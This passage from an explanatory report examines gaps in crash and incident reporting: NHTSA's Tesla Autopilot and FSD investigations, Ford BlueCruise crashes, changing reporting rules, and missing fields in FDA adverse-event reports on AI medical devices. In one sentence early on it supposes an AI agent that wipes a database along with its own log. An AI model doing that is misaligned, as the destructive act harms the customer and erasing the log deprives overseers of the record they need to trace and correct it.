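Outside records confirmed the gap. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla had not received through telemetry. It did not publish how many, so outsiders can't calculate the share of Autopilot crashes that telemetry captured. An investigator could estimate that share by starting from police records, using the cars' onboard recorders to identify the Autopilot crashes, and counting how many of those Tesla had received through telemetry. The estimate would be too high if the police also tended to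 miss the crashes that telemetry missed.

Developers of AI agents could look for similar outside records. If an agent wipes a database along with its own log, the company that hosts the database may still have the customer's request to restore a backup.

Even with these gaps, the crash records were good enough to identify a defect. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes that allegedly happened with Autopilot in use. In 211 of them, 13 of which were fatal, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Another 131 were indeterminate, so between 211 and 342 of the 956 were frontal crashes of this kind. Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 frontal crashes, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. NHTSA concluded from what happened in the crashes, without needing a crash rate, that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla had already recalled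 every model with Autopilot in December 2023.

### Why companies with less data report fewer crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes if a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the resulting data are not representative. A company with advanced telemetry may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to call, even if its cars are no more dangerous. Most of the other carmakers that NHTSA questioned during its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot relied mainly on customers' claims.

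A company can miss serious crashes involving its own products. In early 2024, two Fords using BlueCruise, the company's hands-free driving system, hit stationary cars and killed three people. According to Consumer Reports (2026), Ford learned of the first crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the second a month later from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The car in the second crash was enrolled in two of Ford's data-collection programs. One recorded nothing from the trip, and the other's last data point came 23 seconds before the impact.

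The NTSB also traced how Ford had learned of the 35 crashes it reported between July 2021 and December 2025:

| Source | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Driver or a representative | 16 |
| Unknown | 11 |
| Telemetry | 2 |
| Complaint to NHTSA | 2 |
| Other | 4 |

In one of the two telemetry cases, the driver had also reported the crash. A record that relies so heavily on drivers will tend to miss crashes in which the driver died or had a reason not to report it.

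The duty to report begins when a company receives notice of a crash. Consumer Reports argues that this lets companies avoid reporting by not collecting crash data, and wants the duty to cover any company with the technical ability to monitor its cars. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) replies that "notice" already includes information from any source, such as news stories and lawsuits. Even under that definition, a company has no duty to report a crash until information about it reaches the company.

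### What later investigations and rules changed

According to Claims Journal (2025), NHTSA opened an audit in August 2025 because Tesla had filed some reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA listed more than 120 possibly late reports and asked about faulty communication modules and customer claims Tesla may never have reported. The question about modules excludes crash damage, so it doesn't address the broken antennas.

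Late reports make recent months look safer than they were. Suppose 30% of reports take more than six months to arrive. A software version that has been on the road for six months will appear to have had at least 30% fewer crashes than it did, while most reports about the previous version have already arrived.

In a separate investigation, NHTSA is examining crashes that happened in glare, dust and other poor visibility while Tesla's Full Self-Driving system was on. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that Tesla could not identify such crashes consistently because of limits in its data and labelling, and so may have under-reported them. Tesla reported one fatal crash seven months after it happened. NHTSA moved the investigation to a more advanced stage in March 2026.

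Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because the car was towed (Consumer Reports, *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*). A fall in reports after that date could therefore come from the rule change. In May 2026, NHTSA kept the amended rules and declined to collect mileage from every company, because it uses the reports as an early warning, not to compare crash rates. It checks the reports against police reports, news stories and complaints.

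The NTSB wants NHTSA to require new cars with these driver-assistance systems to have telemetry that notifies the carmaker of reportable crashes. This would address Ford's problem, but it would solve Tesla's only if the equipment survived the crash.

Investigators can sometimes find out how often a system was used, which lets them calculate an incident rate. Electrek reports that NHTSA found 159 incidents in "millions" of sessions with Tesla's Summon feature, which moves a car without anyone in the driver's seat. If there were at least two million sessions, the rate of known incidents was below about 1 in 12,000 sessions. The true rate could be higher, because nearly all the reported crashes caused only minor damage, and owners may often not report such crashes.

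### Adverse-event reports on AI medical devices

Manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions involving their medical devices. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 such reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Important fields were often missing, and more often than for devices in general:

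| Missing field | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

These percentages may mostly reflect the habits of a few manufacturers. Two products, a blood-glucose monitor and a machine that identifies microbes, account for 63% of the reports. The paper states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but the four largest product categories in its table add up to 82%.

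A device with many reports isn't necessarily dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that its manufacturer may be more diligent about reporting, and the database does not record how often people use each device. Some reports also wrongly attribute harm to the device. The two reports classified as deaths both involved the glucose monitor, but the evidence didn't connect either death to it. Conversely, a remote patient-monitoring system had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts.

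Unreported events bias the count downwards by an unknown amount. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* concludes that under-reporting makes the database unusable for estimating how common any event is. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, describes a study covering all kinds of devices, in which nearly 30% of reports were late or lacked dates. More than 95% of reports come from manufacturers, so the database contains little independent evidence of what manufacturers leave out.

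Hospital records could provide an outside check on the FDA's reports if they showed which patients had used a device and what happened to them. Researchers would then have to match those patients to the reports, which is difficult because every report on an AI device lacks a location.

Some failures can't be identified from an individual report. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. The device is badly calibrated, but no single patient's result proves it, because even if the estimates were accurate, about one patient in five would not have the disease. Detecting the problem requires comparing the predictions with the outcomes for the whole group.
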